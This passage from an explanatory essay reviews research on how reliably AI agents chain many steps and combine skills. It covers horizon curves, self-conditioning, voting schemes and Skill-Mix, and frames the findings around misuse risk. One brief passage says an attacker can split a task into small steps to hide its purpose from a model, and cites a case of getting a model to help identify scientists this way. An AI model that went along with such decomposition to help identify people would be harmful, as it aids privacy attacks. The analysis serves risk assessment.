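| Success on an eight-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

The first row matters most to someone who needs an agent to be reliable, and a falling rate there is bad news. A person who wants to misuse an agent may need only one success in ten attempts, and by that standard an eight-hour task goes from practically impossible to feasible.

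The scale parameter has improved in newer models, while the shape parameter has hardly changed over the years. This means that newer models fail less often at every point of a task, but their failure rate doesn't drop any faster as they proceed. Ord was surprised that this held even for Claude Opus 4.5, and suspects that the data for any individual model are too noisy to support a firm conclusion.

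### What the curve can't reveal

A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, would produce the same curve as agents that recover from mistakes or settle into a task once they have understood it. For example, suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of eight hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 92% of the easy ones and 6% of the hard ones, which averages 49%. On four-hour tasks, it fails practically all the hard ones but still completes 71% of the easy ones, for an average of 35%. If all tasks were equally hard, with the same 49% success rate at one hour, the rate at four hours would be 6%.

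Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proved that every Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less could come from tasks that each have a constant failure rate, or even from tasks in which the rate rises. The same is true of the slightly different curve that METR uses, as long as it is not too steep. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

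Zhao suggests comparing repeated runs instead. If the failure rate is constant within a task, completing a one-hour task twice is exactly as hard as completing a two-hour task of the same difficulty once. The two-hour task is easier if the rate falls, because failure is then less likely in the second hour than in the first, and harder if the rate rises. METR's records contain several runs of the same tasks, so Zhao could make this comparison.

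None of the models showed clear evidence of a falling failure rate. For the five frontier models in METR's older dataset, the results contradicted a constant or falling rate on average. In the newer dataset, the answer depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method assumes that repeated runs are independent, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that a long task resembles a short one that continues. METR's data can't confirm these assumptions. The failure rate may also appear to rise only because human time is a poor measure of how difficult a task is for agents. The paper is a single-author preprint, but it makes a solid case that the horizon curve alone is not evidence that agents recover from errors.

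An agent with a one-hour horizon may complete some eight-hour tasks almost every time because they happen to be easy for it. Its average success rate on eight-hour tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether it can reliably complete a particular dangerous task of that length.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where it keeps its current measurements, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so this is only a lower bound. High reliability is also hard to infer from a 50% horizon. If 16 hours were the exact horizon, a constant failure rate would imply 99% success on tasks of up to 14 minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 would imply it only on tasks of less than one minute. Ord notes that the Weibull curve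 and METR's own curve fit the data about equally well, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty.

The horizon also depends on the choice of tasks. A program could score every task in METR's original set, agents did not have to deal with other agents, and resources were plentiful. A burglar, by contrast, may face someone trying to stop him. In some fields, the time a task takes humans hardly predicts how difficult it is for AI. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) excluded benchmarks on which, for most models, each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's original tasks, the factor was about 1.8.

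### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues could track the failure rate within a single task because they knew the right answer at every step. In another version of their experiment, the model received one word per turn and had to report the running total. The researchers gave it the dictionary and told it exactly what to do, so it needed no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than smaller ones, even when both had been almost perfect on the first turn.

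The models also became less accurate on single turns as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model correctly added the new number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so old mistakes did not count twice.

One possible cause was the growing length of the conversation, and another was that the model's own mistakes made further mistakes more likely. To separate the two, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so length alone had little effect at that size. But the more wrong answers the conversation contained, the worse the models did. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and increasing model size did not reduce it. They suspect that it comes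 from the way models learn to predict text, since a page full of wrong sums will probably continue with another.

Self-conditioning makes long chains harder than the formula with a constant ε predicts. After the first mistake, ε rises and recovery becomes less likely. The researchers also found this effect in more realistic tests of agents, including simulated household tasks and online shopping.

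Reasoning models seem to avoid the problem of earlier errors causing later ones. When Sinha and colleagues let the Qwen3 models think before each answer, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for the right result instead of continuing the pattern. They may also approach each turn afresh because their earlier reasoning is removed from the record. The models' written reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers, which fits the second explanation. Ordinary models also improved when the researchers removed old turns from the conversation, but telling them to check their own answers only partly solved the problem.

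Written reasoning also lets a model complete more steps in one turn. DeepSeek-V3 could not add up more than six numbers when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed over 100. Only the Qwen3 experiment shows that reasoning removes self-conditioning, so other models may differ. But an attacker can choose a reasoning model or clear the conversation after every step, and neither requires expertise.

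### What checking buys

Checking and repeating steps can help more than using a better model. If a model gets each step of a 32-step task right half the time, and nobody can see a mistake until the end, a complete run succeeds with probability (1/2)³², or about once in 4.3 billion runs. If every step is checkable, meaning that its success or failure is visible before the next one begins, the model can repeat a failed step until it works. Each step then takes two attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 64 step attempts.

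If each step in a chain of n steps succeeds with probability p, finishing the chain takes an average of (1/p)ⁿ complete attempts without checks, or n/p step attempts if each step is checked and retried when it fails. The number of attempts grows exponentially with the length of the chain in the first case and in proportion to it in the second.

Even imperfect checks greatly reduce the number of attempts needed. Suppose a check accepts every correct result and one in twenty wrong ones. About 95% of the accepted steps are then correct, and the chance that all 32 are correct is 21%. If a final test shows whether the whole task worked, the model would need about 290 step attempts on average to complete it. That is more than the 64 needed with perfect checks, but far fewer than the billions needed with no checks.

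The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but repeated runs often aren't. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of cases, all of a model's runs on one of METR's tasks had the same outcome, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The extra guesses about where a photo was taken showed the same tendency. If a model lacks the skill for one step, it can't complete the chain by retrying that step.

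For retries to help, a failed attempt must also be harmless to the person making it. A programmer can run faulty code a hundred times, but someone guessing a password may lock the account after three attempts, and a stranger who approaches the wrong woman can't undo it. If any mistake ends the attempt, checks bring no benefit and the chance of success is again one in 4.3 billion. How much weak composition protects against a dangerous task therefore depends heavily on how many of the task's steps are visible and repeatable, which is one reason to study simulated network attacks as well as puzzles.

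The software around the model can do much of the checking. This software, which Chen and colleagues call the harness, passes the model's instructions to other programs, stores results, and handles failures. They report that the harness often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete, and that the same model gets further with a better one. A time horizon therefore describes a model together with its harness, and a better harness may let a model complete a task it fails at today, without any new training.

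### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues built a system that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading reasoning models could solve the puzzle with five or six disks, which takes up to 63 moves, but their success rate quickly dropped to zero as more disks were added.

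The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning. Each call gave it the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it had to return only the next move and the resulting position. The next call started from that position. Because no call included the long history of moves, a growing record of past mistakes couldn't cause further errors.

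The system made at least three calls for every move and let them vote. It accepted an answer once that answer had three more votes than any other. Suppose each call is wrong with probability ε, and all the wrong calls give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. With a required lead of d votes, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 / (1 + (ε/(1 − ε))ᵈ)

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, roughly the model's rate on its shorter responses, calling the model once per move would give almost no chance of reaching the end. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would raise that chance to about 35%, and requiring a lead of three would raise it to about 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would require only a few more votes per step.

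Voting works only if the calls don't all make the same mistake. In a trial with 10,000 random moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong in two separate runs. But during the full solution, a few positions were repeatedly difficult, and one needed 18 rounds. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long responses were much more likely to be wrong, and that badly formatted ones often came from confused reasoning. Their system discarded such responses instead of repairing them, which reduced shared mistakes.

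The puzzle is a favorable case for this method. The procedure for solving it is well known, and the researchers put it in the prompt. They also knew in advance how to divide the task, and the next move depends only on the position of the disks. All the moves are about equally difficult, and each has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by looking for identical text. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from devising one, and their experiment tests only how well models carry one out.

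Few dangerous tasks come in this form. An attacker breaking into a network doesn't know in advance how many steps there will be, and two good plans may look completely different. Voting also fails where the model is usually wrong. Even if half the calls give the right answer, when the other half agree on the same wrong one, both answers are equally likely to win, however large the required lead. A check against the outside world still works then, because it can identify a correct result even if most attempts fail.

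Meyerson and colleagues are working on the missing parts. In preliminary experiments, they had some agents divide a problem into smaller ones, others vote on the proposed divisions, and others solve the pieces. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, a kind of problem GPT-4 failed at in 2023. They acknowledge that some important problems may have no useful division into simple steps, or none that anyone can find with reasonable effort.

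They also expect that dividing work into small steps will make AI safer, because overseers can restrict what each agent sees and does. That helps when the overseers control the whole system, but an attacker who controls it can use the same restriction to hide the purpose of the work. Li got a model to help identify scientists from their interviews this way.

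## Do larger models combine skills they never saw together?

In the million-move solution to the Towers of Hanoi, the model only had to carry out a procedure that people had worked out long before. A model is much harder to predict if it can combine skills in ways nobody has shown it. One skeptical view, often summed up as "stochastic parrots", is that everything a model does was already somewhere in its training data. If so, a model could complete only dangerous combinations that somebody had already written down.

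### Why lower loss should bring larger combinations

Arora and Goyal gave a mathematical reason to expect more than this. They model language as a graph that links each piece of text, between a paragraph and a few pages long, to every skill a reader needs to understand it. They assume each text needs k skills, picked at random.

Understanding is measured with questions about the texts. In a classic example, the text is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence," and the question is who feared violence. A person will answer that the councilmen did. A model that can't work out what "they" refers to will give the councilmen and the demonstrators a probability of about one half each.

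This kind of confusion also raises the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. Some loss is unavoidable, because people can continue a sentence in many ways. Arora and Goyal treat the rest, the excess loss, as a measure of how much the model misunderstands. They take the size of the excess from a scaling law, a formula that other researchers had fitted to experiments with models of different sizes:

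loss = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and 1.61 is the unavoidable part of the loss. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.86. Multiplying both N and D by ten reduces the loss only to 1.73, but that halves the excess over 1.61, from 0.25 to 0.12.

A model's error rate on texts limits how uneven its skills can be, because texts mix skills at random. Consider a model that misunderstands 10% of texts, where every text needs eight skills. If the model always failed at a fifth of all skills, about 83% of texts would need at least one of them, so it would misunderstand far more than 10%.

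The exact theorem covers any pattern of mistakes. If the model misunderstands a share θ of texts, then at least a share 1 − α of skills have an error rate of at most βθ, for any α and β (with β above 1 and αβ below 1) that satisfy

H(θ) < kθ · D(αβ ‖ α)

where H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) and D(q ‖ α) = q log(q/α) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − α)). For eight skills per text and 10% of texts misunderstood, at least 80% of skills have an error rate of at most 31%. If the model misunderstands only 5% of texts, that limit falls to about 16.5%.

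To extend this to combinations, Arora and Goyal join texts into bundles of two and count a bundle as misunderstood if the model gets anything in it wrong. A model that misunderstands 5% of texts misunderstands at most 10% of bundles. Each bundle needs sixteen random skills, which make eight random pairs. The bundles therefore have the same structure as the original texts, with pairs in place of single skills, so, by the same theorem, at least 80% of pairs have an error rate of at most 31%. The larger model is at least as good at pairs as the smaller one was at single skills.

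Repeating the argument gives a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in scale doubles the number of skills a model can combine. If both parameters and data grow tenfold, training takes about a hundred times as much computation, so scale alone is an inefficient way to raise that number. But the theorem gives only a lower bound on improvement, so models may improve faster.

Arora and Goyal illustrate this with 10,000 skills and a model that is good at single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold increases, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens should be good at most sets of eight skills. There are more than 10²⁷ such sets, so its training data could have included only a tiny fraction of them.

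### What the theory takes for granted

The assumption that skills mix randomly is a strong one, because real texts group related skills together and a dangerous combination may need two that rarely appear together. Arora and Goyal allow for separate subject areas, such as science and finance, but then they can't predict how quickly a model improves in each. Their guarantee applies only to texts like those in training and to sets of skills no larger than a single text requires. It also covers only most sets, so it doesn't guarantee competence at any particular dangerous set. Models should become competent at rarer skills later, which may delay combinations that depend on obscure expertise.

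They also assume that errors on the questions track excess loss to within a factor of about 1.1. They prove that suitable questions exist, but the ones in the proof are artificial and ask which of two lists contains the next word. They acknowledge that two models with the same loss can differ somewhat on real tasks.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used several thousand models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best benchmark scores that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining computation. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models also fit later ones well. In mathematics, the best attainable score for the same amount of computation kept rising. The study doesn't measure loss on the questions that the theory uses, but it suggests that a rule based on scale alone can underestimate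 progress.

### How Skill-Mix works

The theory concerns understanding texts, which is a different task from writing one that combines several skills. *SKILL-MIX* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023), which Arora and Goyal co-wrote, tested whether models could write such texts. The researchers chose 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and modus ponens (if P then Q; P; therefore Q), and 100 topics, such as sewing, dueling and beekeeping. Every skill had an entry or listing on Wikipedia, so the models had almost certainly read about it. The researchers published only ten of the skills and ten of the topics, to make it harder for developers to train for the test.

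Each question asks the model to write a text on a random topic that uses k random skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The prompt names and defines each skill and gives an example, and the model can then revise its first version. When asked to combine four skills in a text about dueling, GPT-4 wrote the boast of a duelist who calls the fight a "dance with steel" (metaphor) and thinks his victory is as certain as the fall of an object (folk physics). He reasons that he must be nimble because most renowned duelists are (statistical syllogism), and says that if he loses, the uneven ground will be to blame (self-serving bias). The text was one sentence too long, which GPT-4 corrected when asked to check it. The researchers tried some four-skill questions themselves and needed more than seven minutes for each.

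A grading model, usually GPT-4, gave each text one point per skill and one point each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit. Models wrote three texts for each combination of skills. The grader marked each text three times, the majority decided each point, and only the best of the three texts counted. The table shows how often models got full marks from GPT-4, usually across 100 combinations. In the harshest version, a text earned no point for a skill it mentioned by name, and the researchers left out the 17 skills that occur in at least 5% of ordinary text passages.

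| Full marks, best of three texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 | k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, harshest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-70B, harshest version | 22% | 0% | 0% | not tested | not tested |

GPT-4's scores fall steeply, but its success with each skill falls much less. Under the normal grading, it showed 96% of the requested skills at k = 2 and 84% at k = 6. If each of six skills appears independently 84% of the time, all six appear 35% of the time, close to the 29% it achieved. Most of the decline therefore comes from having more chances to miss a skill, as in a long chain of steps.

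Counting only the best of three texts also makes the models look more reliable than they are. A 29% success rate over three texts means between 10% and 29% of individual texts earned full marks.

The evidence that size matters is weaker than GPT-4's lead over the other models suggests, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5. The three LLaMA-2 models, which shared training data and methods, have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and scored 5%, 22% and 28% at k = 2. But at k = 3, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 5% and the largest scored 2%. Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did no better overall than LLaMA-2-70B, though it ranked higher on a popular leaderboard. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers trained some of these models specifically for leaderboards, at the expense of more general abilities.

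### Had GPT-4 seen the combinations before?

Yu and colleagues couldn't search GPT-4's training data, so they estimated how many of the combinations it could have contained. Let p be the average frequency of a skill in text, q the average frequency of a topic, and L the number of sentences in the training data. If skills and topics occur independently, a particular set of k skills appears together with a particular topic on average pᵏqL times. Let a be the share of combinations on which the model earns full marks. The share of its correct answers that could repeat a combination from training is then at most

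pᵏqL / a

Yu and colleagues used RedPajama, a public collection of 1.2 trillion tokens, as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. GPT-4 judged whether random three-sentence passages showed a given skill or topic. After removing the common skills, their upper estimates were 0.0144 for p, 0.0022 for q and 50 billion for L. With five skills, pᵏqL is 0.068 and GPT-4's score in the harshest version is 0.12, so at least 43% of its correct answers were new. With six skills, about 99% were new. Yu and colleagues claimed only that more than a third were new in both cases. With four skills, an average combination could have appeared almost five times, so the calculation can't show that any answer was new.

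The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that skills occur independently. A writer who uses one rhetorical device may well use others nearby. Yu and colleagues checked independence only for pairs of skills, because checking larger sets was too expensive. But every pair in a set of events can be independent even when the whole set is not. For example, if two fair coins are tossed, knowing how one landed doesn't help predict whether they match, but knowing how both landed determines it.

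The claim about five skills fails if the combinations are just 18% more common than estimated. Five skills form ten pairs, and if each pair occurs together 2% more often than chance and these effects multiply, the combinations are 22% more common than estimated. Such a small excess in each pair would be hard to detect, because two average skills share only about one passage in 4,800. But the researchers used upper estimates, and if the true value of p were 10% lower, the number of repeats would fall by 41%. The claim about six skills would hold even if the combinations were 50 times more common than estimated.

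The estimate also depends on passage length and the size of GPT-4's training data. The skill frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but a text with six skills may have five sentences. If each skill is five-thirds as likely to appear in the longer passages, up to 26% of the correct six-skill answers could be repeats. If GPT-4's training data was instead ten times larger than RedPajama, up to 12% could be repeats. The claim holds under either change alone, but not under both together.

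The calculation also counts a familiar set of skills as new if the topic is new. Without the topic, the expected number of appearances in the training data is pᵏL, which is 31 for an average set of five skills, so GPT-4 may only have applied a familiar set to an unfamiliar topic. For six skills the figure is 0.45, so most sets were probably absent. But GPT-4 succeeded on only 8% of combinations, and the calculation doesn't rule out that all of these used sets it had seen, though that seems unlikely. Skill-Mix therefore gives fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could write new combinations of six skills and a topic, but weaker evidence that the sets of skills themselves were new.

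### What a short text leaves out

Skill-Mix also makes combining skills easier than it is in most dangerous tasks, because its prompt lists the skills to use and explains them. The stranger with the platform photo might ask only who the woman is, so the model would have to work out for itself that it needs a timetable. Skill-Mix is a more realistic test of how a model would help someone who already has a plan, because that person can list the skills in the prompt.

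The skills in a Skill-Mix text also don't depend on each other's results. A text loses one point for a weak metaphor, but the syllogism in the next sentence can still be valid. Success on six skills at once therefore doesn't show that a model could complete six steps that depend on each other.

The grades are also uncertain. LLaMA-2-70B gave its own texts full marks 90% of the time at k = 2 and 47% at k = 3, while GPT-4 gave them full marks 28% and 2% of the time. Yu and colleagues found that LLaMA-2 favored smaller models in its family and that GPT-4 had a similar but weaker bias towards its own family. This bias probably doesn't explain GPT-4's lead, because LLaMA-2-70B also gave GPT-4's texts full marks 63% of the time at k = 5 and 27% at k = 6. Human graders aren't clearly better, since five language researchers who marked the same texts disagreed with each other about as much as GPT-4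 disagreed with their average.

### Gradual growth or a threshold?

In Arora and Goyal's account, the number of skills a model can combine grows gradually, so evaluators would see it succeed with pairs before sets of four. Nayak and Varshney (2024) propose in *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* that the ability to combine skills instead appears at a threshold.

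In this theory, skills come in levels, and advanced skills build on simpler ones. A model links two skills of the same level if its training texts combine them often enough and it has already learned the simpler skills behind both. The crucial assumption is that a model that has seen skill A used with B, and B with C, can combine A with C even if it has never seen them together. The model can do a task if a path of links connects all the skills involved.

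The threshold comes from a standard result about random networks. If each skill has d links on average, the share g of skills that belong to one large connected group satisfies

g = 1 − e^(−dg)

When d is 1 or less, the only solution is g = 0, so there is no large group. At d = 2, g is about 80%. A task that needs m skills succeeds at least gᵐ of the time, so a five-skill task goes from practically impossible at d = 1 to 32% at d = 2 and 74% at d = 3. With 1,000 skills, the training texts need to combine only 1,000 of the 499,500 possible pairs, or 0.2%, to give an average of two links per skill. The model could then combine about 64% of all pairs.

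Performance can also stall and then rise again. If a task sometimes needs basic skills and sometimes advanced ones, accuracy rises when the basic skills connect, then stays flat until the advanced ones do. Nayak and Varshney conclude that a plateau may be a sign of further jumps. If they are right, a model's failure to combine dangerous skills is only weak evidence that a somewhat larger model would also fail.

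This argument depends mostly on the assumption that links carry over, which Nayak and Varshney assert without testing. The small models that Karmim and colleagues trained on invented biographies are a counterexample, at least for silent composition, because they learned to combine facts about some people but could not do the same for others. Nayak and Varshney also chose the parameters behind their published accuracy curves, so the curves show that the theory can produce jumps and plateaus, but not that real models follow it.

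The Skill-Mix scores can also be explained without a threshold. When the models must combine four skills (k = 4), the rate of full marks jumps from 8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 52% for GPT-4, but the share of skills shown rises only from 54% to 88%. Raising each share to the fourth power gives 9% and 60%, so steady improvement in single skills is enough to produce most of the jump. Two models can't settle whether a threshold exists, however. Evaluators who want an early warning should therefore record partial as well as complete success.

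### Results on newer models

Nobody seems to have published Skill-Mix scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. Later work has tested older or smaller models. *Sparse Mixture-of-Experts for Compositional Generalization* (2024) reports scores for the 132-billion-parameter DBRX, and *Skill Neologisms* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on two of the ten public skills. Zhao and colleagues used Skill-Mix to study whether fine-tuning on small sets of skills helps with larger sets.

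The closest evidence on recent models comes from *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Arora also co-wrote. Its benchmark, Skill²-Bench, covers 558 skills in nine fields, including mathematics, coding, planning and creative writing. Each task has two to ten steps. Neighboring steps come from different fields, and each step after the first depends on the previous answer. For example, a model might have to solve an equation, use the result to plan a schedule, and then extract information using that schedule. This design avoids one of the main weaknesses of Skill-Mix.

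He and colleagues compared accuracy on these mixed tasks with accuracy on multi-step questions that needed only one skill. The table gives averages over five fields.

| Model | One skill at a time | Mixed tasks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 28.4% | 15.8% | 44% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 31.4% | 22.1% | 30% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion parameters | 33.7% | 26.0% | 23% |
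| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 68.2% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 75.0% | 70.7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.7% | 76.3% | 7% |

Within the Qwen3 family, larger models scored higher on average and lost a smaller share of their accuracy on mixed tasks. But when tasks needed only one skill at a time, the smallest model did best on logic and the middle one did best on mathematics. The three leading models lost little accuracy on average, though all of them lost more than ten percentage points on planning. The most common failure was continuing to use the previous step's skill and answer format when the new step needed different ones.

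These scores are averages over single steps, not the share of tasks completed. If its errors were independent, a model that gets 70% of steps right would complete only 17% of five-step tasks without a mistake. Larger models combined skills better on average, but He and colleagues didn't check whether the combinations appeared in training, so the models may have seen them before. Stronger models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have come out since.

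Larger models aren't always better at combining skills, at least among small models. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) reports an experiment in which models with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters had to apply two skills in a single call. The largest applied the earlier skill more often than the smallest (71.5% of outputs compared with 58.6%) but the later skill less often (10.1% compared with 21.7%). The models had learned the later skills well. When they were given the correct result of the first step and had to do only the second, five of the six skills worked at least 99.9% of the time. A user could therefore avoid most of these failures by making two separate calls, as long as the first call gave the right result.

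## Can training teach a model to compose?

Larger models combine skills better on average. If the right training has the same effect as size, an existing model, including one that anybody can download, could learn to carry out a dangerous combination that today's models can't manage. If only size helps, that combination will stay out of reach until somebody builds a larger model, which few companies can afford to do.

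### Practice with pairs and triples

In 2024, Zhao and colleagues tried such training on the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. They used Skill-Mix, the test in which a model writes a short text that shows k given skills. GPT-4 wrote the training examples, and the researchers kept the 13,957 that earned full marks. About 4,100 of these showed one skill, 6,300 showed two, and 3,600 showed three.

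The researchers divided the 101 skills by category to test whether the model learned particular combinations or a more general ability to combine skills. The training texts that combined two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The other 48, including logic and common sense, appeared only one at a time. These are the held-out skills in the table.

| Texts with full marks | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
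|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out skills, before training | 28% | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| Held-out skills, after single-skill texts only | 43% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Held-out skills, after texts with up to three skills | 78% | 37% | 9% | 2% |
| All 101 skills, before training | 24% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| All 101 skills, after texts with up to three skills | 65% | 33% | 15% | 6% |

Training on single skills raised the model's score on one held-out skill at a time from 46% to 87%, but left its score on combinations of three at 5%. Most of the improvement on combinations of three therefore came from training the model to combine other skills.

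Fine-tuning on 14,000 short texts also helped LLaMA-2 more than a fivefold increase in size. With all 101 skills, the fine-tuned model succeeded on 33% of triples, compared with 2% for LLaMA-2-70B in the original Skill-Mix results. However, GPT-4, a far stronger model, wrote the texts, so the training partly passed on an ability GPT-4 already had. The training also helped much less with larger sets of skills. At k = 5, the fine-tuned model scored 6%, while GPT-4 had scored 36%.

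Texts that combined more skills were better training material. Training on 8,000 texts, about 2,000 of them with three skills, improved the model more than training on 10,000 texts with only one or two skills. The advantage held for every k from 2 to 5.

Such texts are rare in ordinary training data, which has many examples of single skills but few of complex combinations. *Towards Compositional Generalization of LLMs via Skill Taxonomy Guided Data Synthesis* (Wei, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents STEPS, a method for producing them. STEPS records which skills occur together in existing tasks and arranges the skills in a tree, with related ones on neighboring branches. It then picks sensible combinations of skills from different branches, and a language model writes tasks that require them.

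Training on 4,000 such tasks raised the score of the version of Llama 3 8B that already followed instructions from 34.2 to 36.3 on WildBench, a benchmark of complex requests. Training on the same number of tasks with randomly combined skills lowered its score to 30.8. Similar versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral gained less than half a point. The paper also reports much larger gains, such as a rise from −25.7 to 23.0, but only for base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. Much of that improvement may have nothing to do with combining skills.

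### Rewarding the right answer

Fine-tuning usually gives a model finished examples to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only makes a model more reliable at what it could already do.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, designed a test that pretraining could not have covered. They wrote 25 functions that change a string, for example by reordering or removing characters, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. Llama 3.1 8B first learned each function separately. The researchers gave it the definitions while it worked through examples, then removed them from the prompts and fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. After that, the prompts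 identified the functions only by name.

Next, the model trained on nested pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), with feedback only on whether the final string was right. The tests used different functions from the training pairs. Accuracy reached 64% on new pairs. It rose from 5% to about 30% on three nested functions and from 1% to 15% on four, although the model had never trained on anything longer than a pair.

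Reinforcement learning on single functions did not have this effect. Accuracy reached about 90% on single functions but stayed below 25% on pairs and near zero on anything longer. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions to the same pair problems also failed, reaching only 15% on pairs and at most 2.6% on triples. So the improvement needed both practice at combining functions and reinforcement learning.

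The ability still weakened quickly as the number of functions grew. If errors are independent, a 64% success rate on pairs corresponds to 80% per function, so triples should succeed 51% of the time and sets of four 41%. The actual results were well below this.

Yuan and colleagues also tested whether the ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 with 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. A model that had learned only the basic skills of Countdown, and had practiced combining skills only on strings, solved 35% of Countdown problems at the three-part level.

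This matters for safety because training a model only on harmless combinations might also make it better at dangerous ones, as long as it already had the skills they required. One transfer between two artificial tasks is thin evidence for that, but because of it, the absence of dangerous tasks from the training data isn't much reassurance.

### What the model must already know

A model has to learn the individual skills before training can teach it to combine them. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, tested this with questions about invented people, which the model had to answer by combining facts from training with facts in the prompt. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall who her business partner was and what he did for a living.

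A version of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters was fine-tuned directly on questions that require combining remembered facts with facts from the prompt. It answered 90% correctly when the chain of relations was familiar, 76% when the chain was new but its relations were familiar, and only 18% when the chain included a relation it had not practiced. Another version, which learned to use the two kinds of facts separately, scored 35%, 28% and 24%, so it did not combine the two abilities well without further training. After reinforcement learning on the combined questions, it improved greatly and did significantly better than the directly trained version on unpracticed relations, where it had already been slightly ahead. The directly trained version gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning. Versions that had learned only one of the two abilities did not generalize well.

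The way reinforcement learning works may explain this. In the common method that these studies use, the model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares the good attempts with the bad ones. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Composition-RL* that the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. A model that solves a problem once in 100 attempts will have at least one success in about 8% of groups of eight attempts. If it succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.08%. A model that lacks one of the component skills would therefore almost never produce a success to learn from.

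Reinforcement learning may fail to teach a model to combine skills it already has. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught the same small Qwen model arithmetic with scrambled symbols in place of the numbers 0 to 10. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems, where each problem after the first needed the previous answer. The model improved substantially if its earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two problems. Otherwise it didn't improve at all, even though it could solve the individual problems.

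Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment, where the model had learned only single functions before reinforcement learning. The practice problems may explain the difference. The string model practiced on pairs of functions and probably solved some of them from the beginning, since its initial score was 5% even on triples. The arithmetic model had to start with at least three problems in a row and may never have solved such a chain. The model in the biography experiment had already practiced chaining, because its "separate" abilities also involved chains of two to five facts. All three results fit the idea that a model needs the individual skills and an occasional success at combining them, and that reinforcement learning can then make those successes common.

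### Why practice on the parts is not enough

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, September 2026; a different group from the one that made Skill²-Bench) compared practice on parts with practice on whole tasks, using lists, search trees and other data structures. One version of Qwen3 4B practiced single operations, such as inserting a number into a list. Another practiced sequences of operations for the same number of training steps.

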